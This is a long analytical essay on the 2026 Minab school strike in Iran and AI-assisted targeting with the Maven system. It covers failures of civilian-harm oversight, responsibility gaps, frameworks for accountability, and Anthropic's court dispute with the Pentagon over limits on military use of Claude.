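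American forces have taken some of these steps since missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. Most of what outsiders know about the American side comes from anonymous officials, because the Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October.

### The strike on the Minab school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). On the first morning of the war, teachers had begun calling parents to collect their children, and many parents said the strike came within half an hour of the first call. Airwars (2026), a British group that records civilian casualties, concludes that at least two missiles hit the school and a pharmacy beside it. Weapons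 experts identified fragments as parts of a Tomahawk cruise missile. Of the countries in the war, only the United States is known to have Tomahawks.

Early death tolls ranged from at least 165, in a report carried by Michigan Public (2026), to at least 175, in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). In April the Minab prosecutor lowered the official figure from 168 to 156, including an unborn child. Airwars gives a range of 157 to 168 and has names for 157 of the dead, 123 of them children. The counts differed partly because the explosions left many bodies that doctors could identify only by DNA.

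A United Nations fact-finding mission also counted 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, but news accounts describe the crime differently. EconoTimes quotes it as "making a civilian object the object of an attack", while Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) lists the school among "indiscriminate attacks". CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) notes that the mission cannot bring criminal cases.

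President Trump said Iran was probably responsible. Admiral Brad Cooper, who directs American operations in the region as head of US Central Command (CENTCOM), told Congress in May that the incident "correlated" with an American strike but did not accept responsibility for it.

### Detecting the harm

After a strike, analysts carry out a "battle damage assessment", first checking whether the weapon hit and damaged its intended target. They finished the first two stages for the Minab strike within a week, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays a CNN report. This is performance monitoring, so a missile passes if it destroys the building at its coordinates, regardless of who was inside.

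Civilian-harm assessment starts from the people who were hurt. The Pentagon built a standing system for it after an American missile killed an aid worker and nine relatives in Kabul in August 2021. Its 2022 action plan set out more than 100 measures and, according to Just Security, required assessment staff at the regional commands. ProPublica reports that before a campaign, these staff map where civilians live and move, and update the "no-strike list" of schools, hospitals and other protected places. Afterwards, it says, a report of civilian harm leads to an assessment or investigation, and the lessons go into training.

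The Pentagon then dismantled most of this system. *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) cites reporting by The Intercept that the central office, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025, and that its remaining staff may not investigate Minab. CENTCOM's team went from ten people to one, although ProPublica reports that the command refilled "a handful" of posts for the Iran campaign. Stars and Stripes (2026) reports that the Pentagon's inspector general found the cutbacks may break federal law. Army Times (2026) reports that the Pentagon had asked Congress in May 2025 to repeal the law that requires the centre.

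According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg's investigation found that no civilian-harm specialist assessed the Minab site before the strike, and linked this partly to the cuts. Former staff told ProPublica that they would have started mapping Iran months earlier. Their claim is plausible, but they are defending their own programme. The American record of the site had also been wrong for about ten years, including when the centre was fully staffed. A larger team would have been more likely to find the error, but could still have missed it.

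The Minab strike was easy to detect. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost at once that the school site had been hit. Smaller incidents, without widely published satellite pictures, are much easier to miss. On 14 May, Cooper said that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The Intercept (2026) points out that the inspector general's report, published at the same time, identified a database that could have helped, but the Pentagon had stopped funding it.

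Five days later, Cooper told another committee that he and his staff had spent the weekend checking 39 incidents from a newspaper article, and that only Minab matched an American strike. A command can do this quickly by comparing each place and time with its own log of strikes. But the result is reliable only if the log is complete and accurate, and nobody outside the command has checked it. The UN mission blames American forces for another strike, on a sports complex and residential area in Lamard, that killed 22 civilians. An outside reviewer would want to know whether Lamard was among the 39.

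### Establishing the cause

The inquiry centres on the Maven Smart System, software made by the American company Palantir. It combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to propose targets, so it is a decision-support system and not an autonomous weapon. Brian Hudson (2026) writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets.

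Put together, the published accounts describe a chain of mistakes:

1. **The building changed.** It was once part of the naval base. Walls and separate entrances appeared between 2013 and early 2016, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes a play area visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. The school also had a website with photographs of its pupils.
2. **The record did not change.** American databases still labelled the site as an IRGC facility. The New York Times reports that Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, whose old data CENTCOM officers used for the coordinates.
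3. **People ignored warnings.** The Pentagon's target-development software contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that commanders disregarded them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.
4. **Maven recommended the site.** Bloomberg's sources said that the system included it among the targets for the first day.
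5. **Officers trusted the recommendation.** The same sources said that some CENTCOM personnel placed too much confidence in Maven.

The fast pace made the last three mistakes more likely. Bloomberg reported that Maven had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. In the weeks before the war, planners had added hundreds of locations to the lists of potential targets, according to a Washington Post report cited in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. American and Israeli forces hit hundreds of places across Iran that morning, including the school (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

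The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. His assessment is consistent with Bloomberg's account, in which Maven informed a human decision, but it does little to settle how much the software contributed. The false record was years old, and officers with paper maps and the same database could have chosen the same building. Maven may still have made the mistake more likely by putting the site on a list that looked freshly checked. If CNN's sources are right, though, software also produced the only warning that could have prevented the strike, and people overrode it.

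Interviews with the people involved could show which of these influences mattered most. In March, CENTCOM appointed a general from outside the command to investigate, and it received the findings in April. An official told CNN, in a report carried by KEYT, that the further delay was due to failures going back years and involving several layers of possible missteps. That is a reasonable explanation for a long inquiry. But other sources said CENTCOM had "locked down" the interviews, so commanders still launching strikes could not learn from them.

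By early July, the Pentagon had also not ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts review all the intelligence about a strike. CNN's sources said this stage almost always follows a noteworthy strike. One source said it could not run alongside the independent investigation. Another pointed to the American strikes on Iran in June 2025, when a third-stage assessment contradicted the president's claim that they had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, and the agency's director lost his job after the press reported it. Officials who remember that have a strong reason not to ask for another candid assessment.

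Bloomberg reported on 15 October that senior officials planned to hold back the Minab findings until after the November elections. Civil aviation handles complicated accidents better. Investigators normally issue a preliminary report of the facts within 30 days, then take as long as they need to determine the causes. A preliminary report on Minab could have alerted every planner in March that the site's record was out of date, without blaming anyone.

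### Which kind of failure it was

If the reported findings are correct, this was mainly a specification failure, because officers wanted to destroy a naval base and their data misdescribed the building. It was not a performance failure, since the missiles apparently hit what their users aimed them at. The alerts also make it a norm failure, because commanders who skip a feasible check to save time put speed above the rule of precautions.

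If the inquiry blames the ignored alerts as well as the database, commanders will have to accept fewer strikes per day or find more people to check the targets. Institutions under pressure tend to blame only the database, because nobody has to defend it.

American officials have also made statements that are inconsistent with a simple mistake. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth alleged that schools in Iran were being used to launch attacks. In May, Cooper referred to "the girl's school that is an active IRGC base". He may have meant only that the base next door was active. If he meant that the school building was still a military site, he had not accepted, as head of the command, that its record was wrong.

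### What Central Command changed

By September, CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026), which summarises reporting by Bloomberg. CENTCOM also changed its procedures. The table sorts the main changes by the failure they address.

| Reported change | Kind of failure | How it could have helped at Minab | Where it could fail |
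|---|---|---|---|
| Maven reassesses the intelligence behind a target | Specification | By showing that the record was older than the wall | Maven cannot correct the official database |
| Maven flags anomalies and helps analysts tell civilian buildings from military ones | Specification | By noticing a playground at a "naval base" | Staff can ignore a flag, as they reportedly ignored earlier alerts |
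| Analysts receive more open-source information | Specification | By turning up the school's website | Many clinics and schools have no website |
| Staff must review and refresh planned targets more strictly before a strike | Specification, and the norm failure of skipping checks | By requiring a recent look at the site | A commander in a hurry may waive it |

These are sensible repairs, and most of them concern the data. The limit on correcting the database is the most serious weakness. Suppose an analyst sees a flag and removes a school from a target list. Unless somebody also corrects the official record, the building will still be listed as a naval base the next time Maven or any other program uses it, and the school's safety will depend on another analyst noticing a flag.

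None of the reported changes lowers the number of civilian deaths that commanders may accept, limits the number of strikes per day, or narrows the kinds of places they may attack. The Pentagon may have reconsidered these limits in secret, since it publishes little about its targeting. But the known policy changes loosened restrictions. Current and former officials told ProPublica that, before the war, the Trump administration had let lower-ranking people authorise lethal force and had broadened the categories of targets.

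A stricter limit on civilian deaths would probably not have saved the children in Minab, because no limit makes up for a false record. A slower tempo would have been more useful, because it gives people time to act on an alert. Target policy could have helped too, since the school was a fixed building whose classrooms would have been empty at night. A rule requiring forces to attack fixed sites at night unless there is a reason to hurry would protect pupils even when nobody knows that the record is wrong. It would also put more people in danger wherever the database lists an apartment building as a barracks, so planners would have to choose the time of attack based on which error they thought more likely.

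### Using AI to check AI

Several of the changes use Maven to check its own proposals for mistakes. Their success depends mainly on where the checking software gets its information. If it reads only the database that produced the target, it will find the same false label and miss the mistake. Recent satellite images and school websites come from outside that database, so the added open-source data is more valuable than more sophisticated software would be.

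Machines have an advantage here because no staff could compare thousands of old records with new images by hand in the days before a war. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 planned targets have outdated records, and that the software correctly flags 90 per cent of those and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 980. Analysts then have 116 flags to check, 18 of them correct. At half an hour per flag, the work takes one team 58 hours. Twenty teams could finish in about three hours, which is a small delay when the targets are buildings that have stood in the same place for years.

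Two outdated targets still get through, and they may now be more dangerous than before. An officer who knows that the software looks for errors may assume that somebody has cleared any target without a flag, which is a form of automation bias. Since 98 of the 116 flags are false alarms, tired analysts may also start dismissing all of them. According to CNN's sources, commanders had already ignored one set of automated warnings. Adding more warnings will not change that unless a flag blocks the strike until a named person has resolved it.

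Pentagon officials told Bloomberg that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that commanders still decide on strikes. The new checks therefore depend on the people who read them, but the Pentagon's staff cuts included the civilian-harm specialists best able to judge a flagged school.

### Checking that a change worked

As with testing before use, a short run without mistakes is weak evidence that a correction worked. If a mistake like Minab happens once in 1,000 strikes on average, a force that changes nothing still has a 37 per cent chance of making no such mistake in its next 1,000 strikes.

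CENTCOM could learn more by planting known errors, much as a force could do to measure how often its officers catch mistakes. In a copy of Maven, it could mix old records of 200 buildings that have since become civilian with records of genuine bases. Ordinary staff would then work through the target list at wartime speed, and CENTCOM would count how many of the 200 civilian buildings were still on it.

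The other way to judge a targeting system is to compare civilian harm before and after its introduction. *Maven's dawn*, an Airwars investigation (Shabibi, 2026), made this comparison for Somalia, where American forces have fought the armed group Al Shabaab for many years. Maven reached Somalia's Baledogle airbase in December 2017, after developers had trained its first models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Shabibi found that civilian harm rose with the introduction of AI, and found no evidence that Maven reduced it.

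The finding counts against the claim that such systems make war more precise as a matter of course. It does not show that Maven caused the rise, since several other things affected the figures:

- **Looser rules.** In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which relaxed the restrictions on strikes. The Nation's *Death From Above* argues that this greater flexibility could be fatal because American forces had too little good information from the ground.
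- **More strikes.** Suppose, purely for illustration, that ten strikes kill five civilians in one year and 40 strikes kill 16 the next. Deaths have more than tripled, although each strike has become slightly less deadly for civilians.
- **Unclear attribution.** Other countries also bomb Somalia. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* praises Airwars' records as an important source but warns that broad criteria for inclusion can assign another country's strike to the United States.
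- **Unknown use of AI.** The number of American strikes that Maven's algorithms assisted is secret, so outsiders can compare periods but not strikes with and without the software.

Politics can change the number of strikes far more than a new program does. According to ProPublica, monitors recorded 21 American strikes in Somalia in 2024 and at least 125 in the first year of Trump's second term, long after Maven was introduced.

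Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that American actions there since 2007 have killed between 91 and 167 civilians, but American forces admit to only five. In 2018, US Africa Command tracked 14 allegations and judged two credible, according to a document obtained by The Intercept (2019). The outlet also found signs that the command may have been counting every man of military age killed in a strike as a combatant. The command has drone footage and intercepted messages that Airwars lacks, so some of its rejections may be right. But the official count of five deaths is too small to show that Maven had made anything better.

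A targeting system can do its job and still add to civilian harm. During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor named Barakat, who lost an arm, said that he and two friends had been driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died. The American military rejected his account and never released the results of a second review. By the standard of performance monitoring, the software succeeded because it found a vehicle. But if Barakat's account is true, that detection led to an attack on three labourers whom a less capable system would have missed.

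Comparing strikes that used AI with strikes in the same place and year that did not would provide better evidence, but the American military may lack the records to do so. An official said at the time that the 2024 strikes in Iraq used AI targeting, and the military later accepted that it had unintentionally killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, in those strikes. Yet a spokesperson told Airwars and The Independent that the military had "no way of knowing" whether specific strikes had used AI. Without such records, the military cannot prove its claims about precision either.

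### A mandatory pause and independent audit

Hudson proposes that Congress make correction compulsory with a "civilian stop rule". If there were credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the military would temporarily stop using the system in comparable missions, independent reviewers would examine the data and the approval process, and the government would publicly explain what part the system had played. Hudson borrows the idea from the "error budget" in software engineering, where a team that exceeds an agreed level of failure stops releasing new features until it has understood and fixed the problem.

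The Red Cross has recommended re-testing or suspending military AI when doubts arise about its reliability or lawfulness. After Minab, the Pentagon instead made Maven a "program of record" in March, while the investigation was under way. That status is meant to secure long-term funding and spread the system across the armed forces. The legal duty to call off an unlawful attack covers only that attack, not the system that proposed it. As Hudson notes, the House bill on decision-support systems would not require a pause either.

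ProPublica reports that military critics of the civilian-harm programme argue that the laws of war and existing targeting procedures already protect civilians, and that extra oversight could have a "chilling effect" on commanders who need to adapt quickly. The same objection would apply more strongly to a compulsory pause. However, commanders as a group are less hostile to oversight than this suggests. According to The Advocate, when Hegseth's office asked them in early 2025 about abolishing the programme, all of them opposed it, although nine accepted a 65 per cent cut in its staff.

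A harder problem is that Maven supports nearly every American strike. Suspending it in "comparable missions" could ground much of an air campaign, or send officers back to older methods that rely on the same outdated database. Neither would have corrected the record at Minab. A narrower pause would do more good. After a strike like the one at Minab, the rule could halt planned attacks on fixed sites whose records nobody has verified in the past month, while still allowing strikes to defend troops under fire. Commanders could resume planned attacks site by site as analysts checked the records.

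The trigger for a pause also needs careful design. Suppose one strike in 5,000 causes harm grave enough to trigger one. A campaign of 13,500 strikes would then be paused between two and three times on average. A country fighting for its survival might find that intolerable, while a country fighting a war of choice should be able to bear it. A true error budget would set a permitted rate of failure instead. This would spare a mostly reliable system from repeated pauses, but a low failure rate does not help the families of the dead, and the number of permitted deaths would rise with the number of strikes.

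An enemy could try to exploit the rule by inventing casualties or blaming its own misfires on the other side. Requiring independent physical evidence would make this difficult. Within nine days of the strike at Minab, investigators outside the military had located a video of a Tomahawk hitting beside the school, and within twelve days reporters had learned of the military's preliminary finding. The rule could therefore require an immediate recheck of similar targets but allow about two weeks to establish the basic facts before a full pause begins.

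The rule could also backfire by giving commands a reason not to find civilian harm. If confirming a dead child halts operations, a staff officer who doubts a report will find it easier to call it "not credible". One former adviser told ProPublica that every command's first reaction is already denial. Whoever decides whether the trigger has been met must work outside the command that carried out the strike and have access to its logs and software. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence could have grown into that role, but its remaining staff may not even look into Minab.

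## Who answers for failures of oversight

A force can know what went wrong with a strike and still correct nothing, because the people who find a fault often can't fix it. Suppose again that a drone destroys an apartment house because its list of 100 barracks mistakenly includes the address. At least six groups of people had a part in that strike.

| Group | What they control | What they can truthfully say afterwards |
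|---|---|---|
| Designers | How the drone finds and attacks an address | "It hit the right address." |
| Data owners | Which buildings the list calls barracks | "We never choose what to attack." |
| Operators | Whether a particular strike goes ahead | "The list was official, and we had a minute to look." |
| Commanders | The pace of attacks and the civilian harm they accept | "Our staff told us the list was sound." |
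| Ministers | Budgets, staffing and general policy | "We do not pick targets." |
| Suppliers | Terms of sale and updates | "We cannot see how the customer uses it." |

An operator who notices laundry on a building's balconies can abort that strike but cannot edit the target list. The data owners can edit it, but perhaps nobody tells them what the drone hit. Checking the list also takes their staff's time, mostly for the benefit of a command they do not work for. The outdated record of the Minab school, for example, came from a different agency than the command that attacked the school.

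When many officials contribute to a decision, outsiders struggle to find anyone responsible for the result, and each official can sincerely believe that the others decided it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands" in 1980. But an official's blame doesn't shrink because others share it. An official who failed to update a record for ten years is fully responsible for that failure, whatever the commander did later.

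### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow had a different worry. In *Killer Robots* (2007) he argued that a sufficiently autonomous weapon would leave nobody to blame at all:

1. A war can be just only if someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths in it.
2. The programmers cannot, if they warned that the weapon might attack the wrong target. A machine that learns will also do things they could not predict.
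3. The commander cannot, because her orders did not determine which target the weapon chose.
4. The machine cannot, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
5. Using such a weapon is therefore unethical.

Step 3 is the weakest. A commander who launches a weapon knowing that she cannot predict its targets has chosen to risk other people's lives, and she can be held responsible for that choice. This reasoning, which underlies tracing, does not cover an error that nobody could have foreseen, but such errors also happen without autonomous weapons. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, after its crew mistook it for a building held by the Taliban, and killed 42 people. The Pentagon disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, because it found that nobody had meant to attack a hospital. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge,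 so an honest mistake may leave nobody criminally liable, whether a person or a machine picks the target.

Simpson and Müller reject step 1. They think the important question is whether the weapon distributes risk fairly, and that public authorities should regulate its design and manufacture. Someone then has to decide how often a weapon may fail, and answer for that decision. The relatives of a person killed within the permitted failure rate may find this a poor substitute for holding someone responsible for the death.

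### Command responsibility and state responsibility

Lawyers often answer Sparrow with command responsibility, under which a superior can be liable for crimes that subordinates commit. Verdiesen cites three conditions for this liability: the superior must have had effective control over the people who committed the crime, known or had reason to know about it, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish it.

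The doctrine fits a commander whose operators misuse a drone, but it fits poorly when the drone itself makes the mistake, because a machine is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. Prosecutors would then have to show that the commander herself committed an offence by launching it.

What the commander had reason to know would matter in that case too. When a patrol drone first kills a farmer, she may honestly say that she expected it to recognise bombs. If she learns from a review that it reacts to anyone who digs, and she launches it again, she no longer has that excuse. Reviewing harm therefore makes later commanders easier to hold to account, but it also gives them a reason to avoid reviews.

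A state can be responsible for a violation even when no individual is guilty. Under the Fourth Hague Convention of 1907, a state is responsible for all acts of its armed forces and may have to pay compensation if they break the rules. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposes extending this idea through "war torts", which would make states pay for serious violations caused by autonomous weapons even when nobody intended them.

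Compensation helps victims but does less to correct the system. In 1996, almost eight years after the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed, without admitting legal liability. The money came from taxpayers, not from the navy officials who had approved the ship's displays. A war tort would put more pressure on a ministry if the compensation came out of the weapon's budget.

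The philosopher Jai Galliott would shift attention to the duties that people and institutions take on beforehand. This is probably the most useful reply for oversight, because a military force doesn't need to prove who was guilty before deciding who must correct an error and by when.

### When the nearest operator takes the blame

When many people contribute to a failure, known as the problem of many hands, organisations under pressure may blame just one of them. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, a human operator with little control absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

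The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 is a good but imperfect example of a human overseer answering for a system's failure. American crash investigators found that Uber had not designed its software to expect pedestrians outside crossings, and had switched off the car's own emergency braking while the software was driving. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. Vasquez had been looking at a phone, so the blame had some basis. But people are bad at watching a car that nearly always drives itself, which was Vasquez's job.

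A targeting officer with 86 seconds per file could easily end up in the same position. Her name is on the approval, while the people who set the pace and neglected the database are harder to identify. Punishing her might satisfy the public, but the next officer would still have to work with the same database and time limit.

Elish's point does not apply to every officer who approves a strike. An officer who had half an hour, recent images and the authority to refuse, but approved the strike without looking at the images, deserves blame. Before deciding whether to blame an officer, investigators have to establish what she could actually have done.

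### Verdiesen's framework for comprehensive oversight

Verdiesen wrote her thesis with the support of the Royal Netherlands Army, where she worked. With her supervisors, the computer scientist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio, she distinguishes accountability from blame. She adopts a definition by the political scientist Mark Bovens, in which a person has to explain and justify her conduct to a "forum", such as a court or parliament. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the person may face consequences. A commander can be accountable in this sense even if she did nothing wrong.

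Verdiesen finds three ways in which such an account can fail:

- **Technical.** Nobody can retrieve what the machine did or why.
- **Socio-technical.** The records exist, but the operators lack the skill or the motivation to interpret them.
- **Governance.** The operators could explain, but no institution makes them do so.

A better log would fix only the technical gap. She therefore uses her framework to look for controls in all three layers before, during and after a weapon's use. The table's nine boxes list the instruments she found in Dutch military practice.

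| Layer | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Mission mandate from the UN or NATO | Targeting process, run by the military itself | Evaluation for parliament, and sometimes a second review five years later |
| Socio-technical | Rules of engagement, command relationships and area of responsibility | A forward air controller, who can allow or withhold the release of a weapon | Report on each use of a weapon, sent through the military police to the public prosecutor |
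| Technical | A setting that determines how freely a weapon may fire | Guidance in some missiles, but nothing in most weapons once launched | Battle damage assessment |

A fully autonomous weapon leaves two gaps in oversight during an operation. No operator controls the particular actions the weapon takes after launch, and no independent institution monitors its use. The targeting process doesn't count as independent supervision because the military runs it. Verdiesen found that reviews often fail to influence the next mandate, because the UN or NATO writes the mandate while a national government reviews the mission.

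An independent monitor could not follow every ten-minute drone flight, but could sample target files during a campaign. Suppose one file in 20 is wrong and the monitor recognises every error. A random sample of 50 files would then contain at least one wrong file with a probability of

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

If only one file in 1,000 is wrong, the figure falls to about 5 per cent. Such a monitor could therefore find a widespread fault within a day, but would probably miss an error involving a single school.

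The framework is more useful for finding missing controls than for finding bad ones. In June 2015 a Dutch F-16 bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, and the explosions killed at least 70 civilians. The Dutch government did not publicly acknowledge its role until late 2019, after the broadcaster NOS and the newspaper NRC reported it. The controls listed under "after use" did not make the truth public during those four years, even though no autonomous weapon was involved.

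### Outside overseers in Britain and the United States

Bovens's definition is also a good way to assess outside overseers. Parliaments, inspectors, courts and journalists differ in whether they can demand an explanation, understand it and impose consequences.

Britain's Parliament can question ministers and, in extreme cases, bring down a government, but it has less success getting details. In December 2023, *Proceed with Caution*, a report by the House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems, asked the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons. The government declined, so ministers can still answer questions about such weapons using a very narrow meaning of the term.

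Official casualty figures also give members of Parliament little useful information. The Ministry of Defence says British air strikes on Islamic State in Iraq and Syria killed or injured more than 4,000 fighters between 2014 and early 2021, and killed one civilian. That ratio is a reason for overseers to examine how the ministry counts casualties.

Overton (2026), in *Britain's military AI revolution*, names secrecy, weak safeguards and reliance on private contractors as reasons to worry about human control as Britain adopts military AI more quickly. Reliance on contractors makes it harder for even a willing minister to answer questions. If the ministry buys targeting software from a foreign company, an engineer abroad may be the only person who knows why it marked a particular house as a target. The company can refuse to explain by claiming trade secrecy, and the ministry can withhold other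 details as military secrets.

The United States has stronger overseers on paper. Congress controls the military budget in detail and can require reports. Its committees questioned Admiral Cooper in public about Minab. The Pentagon's inspector general works inside the department and has access to secret files. But the president can remove inspectors general, and President Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. Even so, the office found in 2026 that cuts to civilian-harm staff may break the law, though it depends on others to act on its findings.

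American courts usually refuse to judge individual strikes because they regard such decisions as matters for the president and Congress. In 2017 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, dismissed a case brought by relatives of two Yemeni men who died in a 2012 drone strike. Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed that precedent required the dismissal, but she called congressional oversight "a joke" and asked who would check the president if judges did not.

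Journalists have filled part of the gap. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that The Intercept had to sue to obtain. Reporters also uncovered much of what the public knows about Minab. But they cannot change anything themselves or compel anyone to answer. Verdiesen notes that Bovens doubts whether pressure from the public and interest groups counts as full accountability, since it lacks formal judgment and sanctions. The effect of reporting depends on a legislature or court taking up the story.

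### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can try to limit military use through its terms of sale. Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, did so and ended up in court.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

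On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. Otherwise the Pentagon would label the company a "supply chain risk", or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

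Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours later, according to *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026). Hegseth made the formal designation on 3 March, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

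That period ended on 2 September. Nine days later the Pentagon was still preparing to finish moving its classified work by October, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The department needed more than half a year to leave its supplier, even though it was determined to do so and had others ready to take over.

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two different laws, and it won in one and lost in the other.

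On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, had denied it a chance to respond beforehand, and had misused the law on supply chain risks. She also stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion of Claude by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view of the risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). An important question was whether a company can be a supply chain risk without intending harm. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*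 (2026) that the majority looked at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had written the law against deliberate, deceptive sabotage.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because that court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the exclusion under the 2018 law stands, even though a district judge found the wider campaign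 against the company illegal.

### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's best argument is that voters can remove a president and Congress can summon a defence secretary, but neither can remove the head of a software company. Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department. If every leading AI company adopted the same restriction, a few executives could in effect decide which weapons a country may have. Their restrictions might not be humane, either; a supplier could, for example, refuse to support an ally it disliked.

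Anthropic's best argument is that it understands how its models behave and fail. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company's proposals came from this understanding, and Anthropic did not think Claude could reliably conduct lethal autonomous warfare. It also argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

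The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic's restrictions were only promises in a contract, so calling them a "veto" overstates Anthropic's power. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. A monitoring tool in the military version recorded risk scores, but Anthropic had no access to them. Anthropic knew how the model failed and the Pentagon knew what it was for, so neither was well placed to notice a dangerous use alone.

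The appeals judges' doubts about AI also help Anthropic's argument. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The judges raised these doubts as a reason for the Pentagon to distrust its supplier, but they are at least as good a reason to keep such a model from choosing whom to kill.

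Neither argument shows that a contract is a good place for these limits. Anthropic's restriction covered autonomous warfare but not decision-support systems such as Maven, and Claude was reportedly used with Maven during the war with Iran. A supplier that refuses can also lose the business to a competitor within hours. The phrase "any lawful use" doesn't settle much either, because the Pentagon's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful and courts rarely review their decisions.

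Congress is better placed than either side to write such limits, because it can bind both the Pentagon and every supplier, and is accountable to voters. It could still use what suppliers know, for example by requiring them to report known failures to an inspector with access to the military's logs. The D.C. Circuit's ruling may discourage such candour, because a company that thinks its model is unfit for a task now has a commercial reason to keep that warning out of its contract.

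### Lawful attacks and a more violent world

The Pentagon treated legality as the only limit it needed. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (September 2026), Schwarz thinks much of the debate on "responsible AI" makes a similar mistake. Its participants focus on how to build systems that comply with the law of war and lose sight of what it means to act ethically with technology that speeds up killing. Schwarz describes responsibility as a relationship between people, in which those who use force must answer to everyone it affects and see them as human beings, not data points.

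Schwarz would therefore ask not only what makes a weapon legally compliant, but also whether people's choices today will lead to more violence in the years ahead.

The law of war is poorly suited to that question because lawyers assess proportionality attack by attack. Suppose a force can prepare 100 lawful strikes a month, each with a small expected number of civilian deaths, and new software lets it prepare 1,000. Every strike may still pass legal review, but nobody in the targeting process has to justify carrying out 900 more. Software that makes attacks quick and cheap may also make a government readier to start a war, and an officer checking one target cannot prevent that.

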